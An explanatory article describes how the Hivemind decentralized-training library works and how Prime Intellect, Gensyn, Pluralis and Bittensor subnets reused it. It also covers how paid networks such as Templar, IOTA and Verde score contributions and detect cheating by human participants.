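# Hivemind's use in crypto and incentivized decentralized training networks

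## What Hivemind provides and what it assumes about participants

Hivemind is an open-source library for training a single neural network over the internet on many computers with different owners. It works on top of PyTorch, a toolkit for building neural networks. The library grew out of Learning@home, a volunteer-computing project. *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts* (Ryabinin and Gusev, 2020) proposed the project so that researchers without a supercomputer could train large models on the public's PCs. Hivemind's developers still describe it as under active development, according to GitPedia's *Hivemind* (2026), a June 2026 copy of the project's GitHub page. As of mid-June 2026, the latest release on PyPI, *hivemind 1.1.12* (2026), dated from January and consisted mostly of maintenance.

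Hivemind has no payment mechanism. It matters to crypto because companies that later set out to build open networks for AI training started from its code or ideas, including Prime Intellect (with OpenDiLoCo), Gensyn (with RL Swarm) and Pluralis.

Training a network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. For each batch of examples, a computer calculates a gradient, which has one entry per weight and gives the direction in which to change it. An optimizer then applies the change. In data parallelism, the simplest way to share this work, each peer (any computer in a training run) holds a copy of the same weights, trains on different data, and averages its results with the others'.

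### Why datacentre methods fail over home connections

Machines in a datacentre typically average their gradients after every batch. A model with a billion weights, at two bytes each, has a gradient of 2 gigabytes. Sending it once takes 160 seconds over a 100-megabit home connection, the speed Ryabinin and Gusev assumed, and the graphics processor (GPU) sits idle for most of that time. They also assumed delays of 20 to 250 milliseconds per message and expected 5 to 20% of computers to fail at least once a day. With a thousand volunteers, a machine would fail every 7 to 29 minutes on average.

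Peers that average in lockstep all wait for the slowest. *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021) warned that one participant with a poor connection can slow such a system by orders of magnitude. Most home computers also sit behind routers that block incoming connections, so two volunteers often cannot reach each other directly without help.

Each standard alternative fixes one problem but leaves another. A central server can collect updates from each machine as they become ready, so no machine has to wait for the others, but the server's connection becomes the bottleneck and some updates arrive after the weights they were based on have changed. Splitting the model across machines helps when it is too big for one machine, but the whole chain stops if any machine switches off.

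### The parts of the library

Hivemind's peers find one another through a distributed hash table (DHT), a key-value store spread across the peers that replaces a central directory. A peer stores a value under a key with an expiry time, and any other peer can use the key to retrieve the value. Entries expire automatically, which suits a network where participants leave without notice. Several peers can also write under the same key without overwriting each other. During training, peers use the table to find partners for averaging and to count how many examples they have processed collectively. They send gradients directly to each other.

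Hivemind has no central server, but a newcomer needs the address of at least one existing member, so somebody must keep a publicly reachable computer online. Diskin and colleagues called these machines "backbone" peers and noted that cheap servers without GPUs are enough. Peers behind strict firewalls can join in client mode, in which they contact others but accept no incoming connections.

The next step is matchmaking, in which a peer supplies a group key and a waiting time and gets back a list of partners with the same key, typically up to 16. Diskin and colleagues found that with several hundred volunteers, most rounds included at least one person with network trouble, so a single global average would fail more often than it succeeded. In *Moshpit SGD* (Ryabinin, Gorbunov and colleagues, 2021), peers average in small groups and change groups every round, so nine peers in groups of three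 can reach the overall average in two rounds, and a failure disrupts only one group.

Within a group, the peers run an all-reduce: an operation after which every peer holds the average of all peers' numbers (gradients or weights). Hivemind uses a version of butterfly all-reduce, in which each peer averages one slice of the numbers for everyone and sends the result back. Suppose four peers each hold a gradient with four entries:

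| Peer | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 | Slice 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 8 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Average | 5 (A computes) | 2 (B computes) | 4 (C computes) | 6 (D computes) |

B, C and D send their first entries to A, which averages them with its own to get 5. Meanwhile, B does the same for the second entries, C for the third and D for the fourth. Each peer then sends its result to the other three, so all four hold 5, 2, 4, 6. Each peer has sent six numbers. A separate central server doing the same job would have to receive sixteen numbers and send sixteen, and its load would grow with the number of peers, while a peer in the butterfly never sends more than twice as many numbers as its own gradient contains.

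If D loses its connection, no peer averages slice 4, because that was D's job. The other three averages are still correct if D had already sent its entries to the others. If it hadn't sent anything, A averages over three peers and gets 4 instead of 5, and B and C also leave D out of their averages.

Hivemind's averaging module handles this with time limits. If a peer takes too long to send its numbers or its results, the others mark it as failed and carry on. Whoever runs the experiment has to choose these limits, since by default there is no limit on the wait for an individual chunk of data. The module's documentation does not specify what A, B and C then do about slice 4. Presumably each keeps its own value (10, 6 and 2), in which case their copies of the model drift slightly apart. To correct such drift, peers also average the weights themselves at regular intervals. If the whole attempt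 to average gradients takes longer than an overall limit, 60 seconds by default, a peer gives up and proceeds with its own gradient.

The slices can differ in size. Diskin and colleagues gave larger slices to peers with faster connections, and let computers without a GPU join just to do averaging. In a test that mixed 8 well-connected servers with 16 slower workstations, this made averaging 1.9 times faster than ordinary all-reduce.

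Hivemind's optimizer combines these parts. A user wraps an ordinary PyTorch optimizer in Hivemind's version and sets a target batch size, say 4,096 examples. Each peer computes gradients at its own pace and adds them up without changing the weights. A fast machine might process 3,000 examples while an old laptop processes 96. Once the peers have processed 4,096 examples in total, they average their gradients and each takes one step. If the number of peers doubles, the steps come about twice as often, but each step still uses roughly the same number of examples, so users do not have to retune the run whenever a peer joins or leaves. A peer that has fallen behind downloads the current weights from another peer. A new peer does the same, as Hivemind's *Quick Start* demonstrates with two peers on one machine.

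There is decent evidence that this works with real volunteers. Diskin and colleagues used it to train sahajBERT, a Bengali language model, with 40 volunteers who contributed 91 devices, usually 15 to 35 of them at a time. Training took eight days, 1.8 times as fast as a conventional run on eight datacentre GPUs, and the two runs learned at virtually the same rate per step. But the organisers also rented 16 cloud GPUs for the run, and they had picked a model that was easy to train over slow connections because it reuses the same weights in many layers and so has only 17 million to send.

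All of this requires every peer to hold the entire model, but the library's oldest part, the mixture-of-experts server, does not. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them on any given input. A peer can host some of these experts on its own GPU and announce them in the DHT, and Hivemind's server handles two kinds of request from other peers. In a forward call, the caller sends inputs and gets the expert's outputs. In a backward call, the caller sends the same inputs and the gradient for the outputs; the server returns the gradient for the inputs and immediately updates the expert's weights. If one of the chosen experts fails to respond, the caller leaves it out and gives the others more weight.

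Ryabinin and Gusev reported that this design kept nearly its full speed with simulated delays approaching 200 milliseconds, while an ordinary split model slowed sharply. They also trained a small language model with 256 experts while a tenth of the requests failed. These tests were deliberately small, and the real network consisted of three rented machines in different regions.

### SWARM and pipeline stages

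Most large models are not built entirely from experts and are usually split by pipeline parallelism, which divides a model's layers into stages held by different peers. The peers pass activations (the intermediate results) forward and gradients back. The pipeline is as slow as its slowest peer and stops when any peer leaves. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) adapted pipeline parallelism to unreliable machines. Three of the paper's four authors also worked on Hivemind, though they published the SWARM code separately.

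In SWARM, several peers hold each stage, and each small batch of data takes its own route through them. A process called a trainer uses the DHT to find the peers currently serving the next stage and picks the one with the least accumulated work, so a machine that is twice as fast gets twice as many batches. If that peer does not respond, the trainer sends the batch to another peer in the same stage and skips the unresponsive peer until it announces itself again. Peers that share a stage average their gradients by all-reduce, which is data parallelism within the stage. Periodically, peers from the least busy stage move to an overloaded one and download its weights. Training can continue as long as every stage has at least one working peer.

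Ryabinin and colleagues argued that sending activations over home connections for every batch gets easier as models grow, and called this the square-cube law. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes on the order of *n*³ operations, but the result contains only *n*² numbers to send. Doubling *n* requires eight times as much computing but only four times as much traffic, which halves the traffic per unit of computing. This reduction applies to the traffic between stages. Averaging gradients within a stage still takes more communication with every weight added, so the researchers compressed data and reused layers to limit it.

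They trained a language model with 1 billion weights (about 13 billion counting each reused layer separately) over connections slower than 200 megabits per second. The machines were cheap cloud servers that the provider could take back at any time. This tested how the method handles sudden departures and slow connections, but not household routers or participants trying to cheat.

### Unpaid volunteers, mostly trusted

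Hivemind's methods deal with peers that are slow or disappear, but mostly assume that a peer that does answer has done the work honestly. In the example above, D alone computes the average for slice 4. If it sends back 60 instead of 6, the others have no second result to compare it with. Ryabinin and Gusev acknowledged that in their own design one expert returning faulty numbers could corrupt the whole network, and they left most of the problem to future work. For sahajBERT, the organisers kept a list of approved participants.

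The volunteers received no money either. Ryabinin and Gusev suggested that people might earn use of the finished model in proportion to their contributions, but Diskin and colleagues still regarded how best to recruit volunteers as an open question. Lists of approved participants and goodwill may be enough for 40 people who want a better Bengali language model, but they are a poor fit for a network that strangers join to earn money, because payment gives people a reason to fake the work.

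Bittensor is the best-known attempt to build that kind of network. It is a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain, and it pays participants in a tradable crypto token. It contains many subnets, each a separate market with its own task and rule for paying miners. Miners are the peers that do the work, which in some subnets means training a model. Other peers, called validators, score that work, and their scores determine what the miners are paid.

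The Hivemind and Bittensor teams have known about each other for years. Hivemind's *Acknowledgements* lists Bittensor as a related project and thanks Jacob Steeves, one of Bittensor's founders, for discussions about networking. It describes Bittensor as a system in which "Each peer trains for its own objective and rewards others for useful features", whereas Hivemind aims to have everyone train one model together. The listing is evidence of contact and a shared interest, but not that either project used the other's code.

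## How OpenDiLoCo, Gensyn and Pluralis reused Hivemind's parts

Hivemind's link to Bittensor may be limited to conversation, but three companies built on Hivemind's code. Prime Intellect was the first, with OpenDiLoCo in July 2024, and Gensyn and Pluralis followed in 2025. Prime Intellect and Pluralis have since replaced many of the parts they took.

### OpenDiLoCo

Hivemind's optimizer averages gradients at every training step. DiLoCo, a method that DeepMind researchers published in 2023, has peers train alone for many steps between averages. A round works like this:

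1. All *k* peers start from the same weights, θ.
2. Peer *i* trains alone on its own data for *H* steps, often 500, and ends with weights θᵢ. An "inner" optimizer makes these updates. It is usually AdamW, a standard choice for language models.
3. Each peer subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The result, θ − θᵢ, is its pseudo-gradient. An all-reduce then gives every peer the average, Δ = (1/*k*) × Σ(θ − θᵢ).
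4. Each peer goes back to θ, and an "outer" optimizer applies Δ as if it were an ordinary gradient. This optimizer uses Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and four peers finish with 0.90, 0.94, 0.92 and 0.96. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.04, which average 0.07. With an outer learning rate of 0.7, and ignoring momentum, the new weight is 1.00 − 0.7 × 0.07 = 0.951.

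*OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024) reproduced DiLoCo in open-source code. It included a short version built on PyTorch's own communication tools, which cannot connect computers behind ordinary internet routers, and a practical version built on Hivemind. Hivemind supplied the DHT for coordination, an all-reduce suited to slow connections, and the ability to keep training when peers join or leave. Prime Intellect added DiLoCo's two optimizers, wrapped in a single object that works like Hivemind's own optimizer. Each peer could be a server with eight GPUs or a whole cluster, with PyTorch handling traffic inside the peer and Hivemind handling the slower traffic between peers.

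The researchers measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text (lower is better). In each row below, data parallelism and DiLoCo used the same amount of data and computing:

| Model | One peer alone | Data parallelism | DiLoCo, 500 local steps | DiLoCo, 125 local steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million weights, 8 peers | 16.17 | 13.68 | 13.73 | not reported |
| 1.1 billion weights, 4 peers | 11.85 | 10.52 | 11.14 | 10.76 |

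With the small model, DiLoCo nearly matched data parallelism while averaging 500 times less often. With the larger model, DiLoCo at 500 local steps improved on a single peer by only about half as much as data parallelism did. Jaghouar and colleagues suspected that the peers were averaging too rarely, since batches four times larger meant they processed four times as much text between averages. Cutting the local steps to 125 closed most of the gap.

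OpenDiLoCo tested the Hivemind version over real distances on four servers with eight H100 GPUs each, in Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware, connected at 127 to 935 megabits per second. Each server trained the 1.1-billion-weight model on its own for about 67.5 minutes at a time, then averaged with the others for about 300 seconds, so averaging took 6.9% of the time. The fastest server lost somewhat more time because it had to wait for the others.

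The 300 seconds is plausible. The peers sent 16-bit numbers, so one pseudo-gradient was 1.1 billion × 16 bits, or 17.6 gigabits. In a butterfly all-reduce with four peers, each peer sends 1.5 times that amount, or 26.4 gigabits. Sending this at the slowest measured speed, 127 megabits per second, would take 208 seconds. The remaining time was presumably spent finding partners and waiting on connections that ran below their measured speed.

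However, this run used 500 local steps, the setting that had produced the worse model. With 125 steps, the peers would have stopped for 300 seconds after every 17 minutes of training and lost about 23% of their time.

DiLoCo also uses compute less efficiently early in training. In the small-model test, the eight-peer model caught up with data parallelism only at the end, after 88,000 steps. Jaghouar and colleagues found that at 44,000 steps it was significantly worse than a model trained with data parallelism, and that four peers would have been a more efficient choice. DeepMind's DiLoCo run caught up sooner, at around 64,000 steps, but it started from a model already trained for 24,000 steps.

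The *OpenDiLoCo* abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, is more cautious than the one in the paper. It describes DiLoCo as "not necessarily a low-communication replacement" for data parallelism, because DiLoCo is less efficient over shorter runs. That is a serious drawback for a network that pays its participants, since it must pay for GPU time however little the model improves.

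### Why Prime Intellect moved on from Hivemind

Prime Intellect's next model, INTELLECT-1, was about nine times larger, with 10 billion weights, and the company wrote a new framework for it called prime. According to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024), prime still uses DiLoCo but not Hivemind. A master key-value store replaces the DHT. Each peer sends it a signal every two seconds, and prime removes any peer that has been silent for six seconds. The peers average by passing data around a ring using Gloo, an existing communication library. A background process measures the connections and reorders the ring to avoid the slowest ones.

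The researchers don't say why they dropped Hivemind, but the most likely reason is memory. The part of Hivemind that averages weights was incompatible with PyTorch's way of splitting a model across the GPUs in a server, so in OpenDiLoCo every GPU held a full copy. Training with AdamW typically takes 16 bytes per weight: 4 for the weight, 4 for its gradient and 8 for the optimizer's running averages. At that rate, a full copy takes 18 gigabytes for OpenDiLoCo's largest model but 160 for INTELLECT-1, twice the memory of an H100. Prime Intellect's launch announcement, *INTELLECT–1*, confirms that the company had to split the model across GPUs to make it fit.

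Speed may have been another reason. In the same announcement, the company claims that prime used bandwidth between datacentres up to 40 times more efficiently than OpenDiLoCo.

Gloo needs all computers to be on one private network, so Prime Intellect connected the peers through a virtual private network, which slowed traffic between continents. Jaghouar and colleagues concluded that an all-reduce over public internet addresses, like Hivemind's, would have worked better. They also kept Hivemind's technique of rounding each number to one of 256 levels before sending it, which makes a pseudo-gradient a quarter of the size it would be with 32-bit numbers. Max Ryabinin, one of Hivemind's creators, co-authored the INTELLECT-1 report. The move away from Hivemind therefore looks more like a response to model size than a rejection of its networking.

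Prime Intellect wrote its own communication library instead of going back to Hivemind. Keiblinger, Sieg and colleagues (2025) presented it in *Prime Collective Communications Library* as a way to keep averaging when peers fail or join partway through. According to Prime Intellect's *Introduction* to the library, a central master node tracks which peers are present.

### Gensyn's RL Swarm

Gensyn's RL Swarm uses Hivemind to exchange text and never averages weights or gradients. It trains models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the scores its answers receive. Each participant trains a separate small model on their own computer and shares its answers with other peers. In the latest version, CodeZero, peers called proposers generate programming problems, and a fixed model scores the answers. The messages travel over Hivemind through Gensyn's GenRL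 library. An answer takes up a few kilobytes, compared with gigabytes for a gradient, so slow connections matter much less. But the swarm does not produce a single shared model, so it does not show whether Hivemind can train one among strangers. According to the project's GitHub page, *RL Swarm*, no official swarms are currently running, though people can still join community-run ones.

### What broke in Node0

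Pluralis wanted to train models too large for any one participant's GPU, so it needed pipeline parallelism. Its first public run, Node0, started in September 2025 with a model of 7.5 billion parameters. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin writes that the company reused Hivemind's DHT, peer-to-peer communication, averaging code and mixture-of-experts server. The server can host a pipeline stage in place of an expert because both handle the same forward and backward calls. The overall architecture came from SWARM, in which trainers send data through the stages. Snewin writes that without Hivemind, Pluralis could not have built Node0 with its limited resources.

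Several of these parts failed under a real workload. Pluralis first tried Moshpit SGD, which needs several rounds of averaging and, according to Snewin, assumes 50 to 100 peers in a stage. Node0's stages had far fewer, and peers often failed to form groups. Pluralis switched to a single butterfly all-reduce across the whole stage, which continues if a peer disappears, and rewrote the matchmaking. Failures were frequent, and sometimes a peer averaged with only 10% of the others. To stop the copies of a stage drifting apart, the peers also averaged a small share of their weights every five steps.

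A less obvious fault involved PowerSGD, a compression method that Hivemind already included. PowerSGD approximates a large table of *m* × *n* gradient values as the product of two thin tables, *m* × *r* and *r* × *n*, and peers exchange only the thin ones. In Node0 this reduced the gradient for one block of the model from about 800 megabytes to 12.5. Each peer stores what the approximation leaves out in an error buffer and adds it to its next gradient. In Hivemind's version, a peer updated the buffer even if the averaging had failed, so the buffer no longer matched what the group had averaged. Pluralis added a backup buffer. A peer updates the backup only after the group has averaged both thin tables, and reloads it after a failure.

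The DHT became a bottleneck too, because peers in every stage were using the same one. Pluralis gave each stage its own.

The remaining problem came from SWARM, whose trainers put new peers at the front of the queue to measure their speed quickly. In Node0, slow peers kept leaving and joining, and each time they joined, they received work before faster peers. Throughput fell until Pluralis started putting new peers at the back of the queue.

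### Agora's two ways of sending less

Agora, the successor to Node0, trained a model of 8.6 billion weights in May and June 2026. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) explains how the system reduces both kinds of traffic in a pipeline: activations passing between stages, and averaging among the peers that hold copies of the same stage.

The model processes text in sequences of 4,096 tokens and represents each token with 5,120 numbers, so the activation passed from one stage to the next contains 4,096 × 5,120 numbers. At 32 bits per number, that is 671 megabits, which takes 3.4 seconds to send over a 200-megabit-per-second connection. A gradient of the same size has to travel back.

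Agora shrinks the activation about 100-fold with subspace networks, an architecture that Pluralis had already used in Node0. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, which stages pass along. If each token had only three numbers and every layer could add only multiples of (1, 2, 2), the total would always be a multiple of (1, 2, 2), and a peer could send just 5 instead of (5, 10, 10). A subspace network works the same way, but with about 51 shared directions instead of one. A peer sends 51 numbers per token, and the next peer uses them to rebuild all 5,120. This reduces the activation to about 6.7 megabits, which takes 0.03 seconds to send.

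The researchers write each layer's output matrix as *W* = *ZU*ᵀ, where *U* is a 5,120 × 51 table of the shared directions. Every stage has *U*, and training adjusts *Z*. This way, the layers' outputs always stay in the shared subspace. Some fixed starting values for each token lie outside it, but both peers already have them, so the sender subtracts them and the receiver adds them back.

The compression is lossless, but it restricts what each layer can add to the total. Avraham and colleagues report that this restriction did not harm training in their experiments.

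Agora dropped PowerSGD for traffic between peers in the same stage. PowerSGD had made each exchange smaller, but peers still had to complete one before every training step, because gradients change sharply from step to step and are soon out of date. Weights change slowly, so peers can average them less often. In Agora, each peer applies its own gradients, and every 20 steps the peers in a stage average a different 5% of their weights, covering all of them in 400 steps. For a typical middle stage, one round involves 181 megabytes per peer, according to Pluralis' *Memory & Communication*, which takes about 7 seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. Peers in DiLoCo also train alone between averages, but they average the whole model at once and need an outer optimizer to apply the result.

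Agora's peers keep training during an averaging round, so their weights have changed by the time the average arrives. Each peer therefore adds the difference between the average and its own weights at the start of the round to its current weights. For example, if a weight was 1.00 when the round began and the group's average was 0.96, the correction is 0.96 − 1.00 = −0.04. If the peer's training has since moved the weight to 0.98, the new value is 0.98 − 0.04 = 0.94. Replacing the weight with 0.96 would have erased the effect of the peer's training during the round.

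Copies of a stage now differ slightly, so trainers have to send each backward pass to the peer that ran the forward pass. A different copy would calculate the wrong gradient.

The weights that newcomers download are usually out of date by the time the transfer finishes, so for 400 steps they only receive averages. They then process real data for another 100 steps to warm up their optimizers before their own weights are included in the averages.

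The averaging is less equal than in Hivemind, because all the peers in a stage send their numbers but only Pluralis's own machines calculate averages. A home computer that disconnects therefore cannot leave a slice without an average. Pluralis also runs the first and last stages itself. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized" and needed specific Pluralis machines.

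At that point Agora still had a separate DHT for each stage and used Hivemind's matchmaking. Pluralis has since replaced the DHTs with a central service called the Metadata Store, which it tested in September 2026 on a 13-billion-weight model, according to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*. The service does all the jobs the DHTs used to do, according to Pluralis' *Training Architecture*: it helps peers find each other, tracks progress and forms groups for averaging. It runs on Pluralis' servers, but activations and weights still travel directly between peers. Agora no longer has separate trainers, so each peer chooses the next peer itself. Peers also average more often, every 5 steps.

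Pluralis gives no reason for the change, but Avraham and colleagues had noted that adding nodes slowed the DHT disproportionately. The documentation still refers to "expert registration", which looks like a leftover from Hivemind's mixture-of-experts server.

Prime Intellect and Pluralis both started with Hivemind's DHT and later moved to a central service to track peers. A central service is probably simpler to operate, but a training run now depends on the company keeping it online.

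| Project | Part taken from Hivemind or SWARM | Part replaced or changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenDiLoCo (2024) | DHT, all-reduce, handling of peers that join or leave | DiLoCo in place of averaging at every step |
| prime (2024) | Rounding to 256 levels | Master store in place of the DHT; ring all-reduce over Gloo |
| RL Swarm (2025) | Communication between peers | Exchange of text in place of averaging |
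| Node0 (2025) | DHT, averaging code, PowerSGD, expert server, SWARM's trainers | One butterfly all-reduce in place of Moshpit SGD; backup error buffer; a DHT per stage; newcomers last in the queue |
| Agora (May 2026) | DHTs, matchmaking, butterfly all-reduce, SWARM's trainers | Sparse averaging of weights in place of PowerSGD; only Pluralis's machines calculate averages |
| Agora (September 2026) | All-reduce, SWARM's flexible routing | Metadata Store in place of the DHTs; direct routing in place of trainers |

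## How participants are paid and how their work is checked

Paid participants can save the cost of running a GPU by faking their work. They could send random numbers or a copy of another peer's gradient instead of computing their own. They could also register one computer under many names to collect several rewards, which is called a Sybil attack.

Several of Hivemind's developers addressed the problem of dishonest peers in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2022). *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) cites their method as a possible addition to a Bittensor subnet but does not adopt it. Paid networks have instead tried measuring how much each contribution helps, recomputing some of the work, and restricting who can join.

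### Templar: payment for measured improvement

Templar, Bittensor's subnet 3, pays miners according to how much their work improves a shared model. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes its payment system, Gauntlet. Templar uses data parallelism, and in each round every miner publishes a compressed update to the weights.

Gauntlet does not use Hivemind. Each miner uploads its updates to its own cloud storage and posts the access key on the blockchain. This avoids the trouble with home routers and gives every upload a reliable timestamp, but the run depends on the cloud provider.

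A validator scores an update by trying it out:

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

Here θ is the model's current weights, Δ is the miner's update, and β sets how far the update moves the weights. L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts D, a random sample of training text. If the update cuts the loss from 3.000 to 2.996, the miner scores 0.004. An update made of random numbers would probably raise the loss and earn a negative score.

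These scores vary widely from one round to the next, and in Templar's run a validator could test only five miners per round. However, Lidin and colleagues found that the order of the miners within a round was informative. The validator therefore ranks the five and updates their long-term ratings with OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. These ratings let the validator compare miners that were never tested in the same round.

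A copied update would still score well, so Gauntlet also assigns each miner its own portion of text every round. A miner that trained on its portion should improve the model more on that text than on random text. A copier's update should do about equally well on both. The validator keeps a running average, μ:

μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) × sign(score on assigned text − score on random text)

The sign is +1 if the update helped more on the assigned text and −1 if it helped less, while γ sets how slowly the average changes. A miner that passes 90% of the time ends up with μ near 0.8, while a copier passes about half the time and stays near 0. The same test catches someone who submits one update under ten names, because each name is assigned different text.

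Validators also run checks that take less computation on a larger group of miners. They look for late, missing or malformed updates, and for miners whose copy of the model is out of date. Each miner sends two weights from every table of weights in its model, and the validator compares them with its own. Every training step moves each weight up or down by exactly the learning rate, so the average difference divided by the learning rate gives a rough count of the steps separating the two copies. With a learning rate of 0.001, an average difference of 0.004 suggests four steps, which is over the limit of three. Each failure cuts μ by 25%, so five in a row leave about 24% of its original value.

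A miner's final score is μ times its rating. To turn scores into payments, the validator subtracts the lowest score from all of them, squares the results and divides each by their total. If three miners are 0, 1 and 3 points above the lowest score, they get 0%, 10% and 90% of the reward, rather than the 0%, 25% and 75% they would get without squaring. The squaring is meant to encourage someone with ten GPUs to run one strong miner instead of ten weak ones.

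Only the 15 highest-scoring miners have their updates averaged into the model, with equal weight. Other miners can still earn something, even though their work is never used in the model.

Templar tested Gauntlet by training a model with 1.2 billion weights for 20,000 rounds. Anyone could register, and miners earned crypto tokens with real value. Lidin and colleagues compared the result with ordinary data parallelism, using 15 peers that each processed 400,000 tokens of text per round:

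| Run | Text processed | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templar | 100–200 billion tokens (estimate) | 51.0 | 71.4 | 59.2 |
| Data parallelism | 120 billion tokens | 51.0 | 71.9 | 58.9 |

The last three columns are scores on standard tests of common sense and school science. The two models are about equally good, which is impressive for a run open to strangers. But although both trained for the same number of rounds, Templar's miners may have processed up to two-thirds more text. They had an incentive to, because processing more text tends to earn a miner a better score.

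Templar's model also learned faster than the comparison model in the first half of the run. Lidin and colleagues suggest, as one possible reason, that miners may have tuned their settings for an immediate drop in loss. Gauntlet would reward such a drop whether or not the gain lasted.

There is less evidence on how Gauntlet handles cheating. Lidin and colleagues simulated three miners: a normal one, one that processed twice as much text, and one that had fallen three steps behind. The ratings quickly distinguished them, but none of the three copied another miner's work. The researchers acknowledge that some malicious behaviour could escape detection and that a single bad update could do damage before the miner's score fell. They limit that damage by scaling all updates to the same size before averaging. Several validators can score miners, but the one with the most crypto tokens staked decides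 which 15 updates count and supplies the model that newcomers download.

### IOTA: payment for work done

IOTA is the training system for Bittensor's subnet 9, with a launch date of 2 June 2025. Miners there used to train whole models separately, so each needed a GPU large enough for the full model. The winner took the entire reward, which gave miners a reason to hoard good models. Quinque and colleagues designed IOTA to train a single model across all the miners. It builds on SWARM, but a central orchestrator assigns the layers and signals when miners should average their weights.

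IOTA pays miners according to how many backward passes they complete. Each pass earns a fixed score, which expires after a set period. To check the work, a validator picks a miner at random, repeats part of its training and compares the results, which only have to be similar. Miners do not know when a validator is checking their work. Unlike Gauntlet, IOTA leaves miners no room to improve on the training method, because a validator can only check work it knows how to repeat.

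In Hivemind's butterfly all-reduce, nobody can check the peer that averages a slice. IOTA also addresses this weakness, by cutting the weights into more slices and giving each one to two miners. With four miners, A to D, there are six slices, one for every possible pair. If D returns false averages for all its slices, its results differ from those of A, B and C, while those three agree with one another. Miners do not know who shares their slices, which makes it harder for them to collude.

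Assigning each slice to two miners doubles the data each miner downloads to average, but it also protects against dropouts, because a slice is lost only if both its miners fail. If 5 of 50 miners fail, 10 of the 1,225 slices are lost.

Quinque and colleagues also proposed CLASP, a way to score contributions. Each piece of text takes a random route through the layers, with one miner per layer, and the orchestrator records the route and the final loss. Miners that often appear on high-loss routes are suspected. Suppose there are five miners per layer, the normal loss is 4.5, and one bad miner raises the loss on its routes by 10%. The bad miner's average loss is 4.95. Miners in other layers share a fifth of their routes with it and average 4.59, while the honest miners in its own layer never share a route with it and stay at 4.5.

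CLASP identified the bad miners in a simulation of 25 miners, but the simulation assumed that bad miners raise the loss by 10%, which a subtler attacker might not do. The designers left CLASP out of IOTA's first release, so payment there depended on spot checks and a count of passes.

### Do Bittensor's rewards follow merit?

Bittensor presents itself as a market that rewards useful AI work. Lui and Sun (2025) tested this claim in *Bittensor Protocol*, using 6.7 million daily records from 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. The rewards were newly created crypto tokens rather than payments from customers. Miners received 41%, validators 41% and subnet creators 18%.

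Lui and Sun compared each participant's rewards with their stake (the crypto tokens they had committed to the network) and with a performance score. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated:

| Role | Stake and reward | Performance and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Validators | 0.80–0.95 | about 0.50 |
| Miners | 0.50–0.80 | 0.10–0.30 |

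Stake was also highly concentrated. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of accounts held 90% of it. In over half the subnets, fewer than 1% of accounts could together control a majority of the stake.

This is a serious problem for the claim that Bittensor rewards merit, though the figures for miners are weaker evidence than they look. Miners can stake the tokens they earn, so high rewards may lead to high stakes rather than the other way round. The performance score for miners also reflects how much validators agree about them, which is not an independent measure of quality.

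The data end on 12 February 2025, the day before Bittensor changed how it divides rewards among subnets, and they predate IOTA, so they are weak evidence of whether Gauntlet or IOTA pays fairly. The concentration of stake still matters for Gauntlet, which gives extra power to the validator with the largest stake.

### Verde: recomputing only the disputed step

Validators in IOTA accept results that are similar but not identical, which leaves some room for cheating. Gensyn has worked on an exact check, *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), in which a client gives the same job to two or more peers. If their answers differ, a referee with little computing power works out who is wrong. The client gets the right answer as long as at least one peer is honest.

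Suppose two peers each train a model for 8,000 steps and end up with different weights. Verde resolves the dispute like this:

1. Each peer sends the referee 20 hashes, one for every 400 steps. A hash is a short fingerprint of the model's state, and any change to the state produces a different fingerprint.
2. The referee finds the first hash that differs. The peers rerun those 400 steps and send a hash for every 20 steps, then rerun the disputed 20 and send one for every step. The referee now knows the exact step where they diverged.
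3. The peers break that step into its individual operations, such as matrix multiplications, and send hashes of each operation's inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation on which they differ.
4. If the peers disagree about which operation comes next or what its inputs are, the referee can settle the matter from the model's specification and earlier hashes. If they disagree only about the output, the referee redoes that one operation.

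The peers rerun only about 5% of the training, and the referee needs roughly a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model. For a model with 8 billion weights, saving 100 checkpoints instead of 20 would cut the rerunning to about 1% of the training but increase the storage needed from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

This works only if honest peers get exactly the same numbers, but different GPUs often don't. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. If a machine keeps three digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and then 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. GPUs split long sums among many processors and may add the parts in different orders.

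Gensyn's RepOps library fixes the order of arithmetic operations. In a matrix multiplication, the GPU can still calculate different entries of the result at the same time, but it must add the terms within each entry in sequence. Arun and colleagues found that this made training a Llama model with 1 billion weights take 67% longer on an A100, a datacentre GPU, and 374% longer on a T4, a less powerful one. If two peers each do the whole job on A100s, they use about 3.3 times the normal GPU time in total. This is still far less than a cryptographic proof that the work was correct, which would take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work itself.

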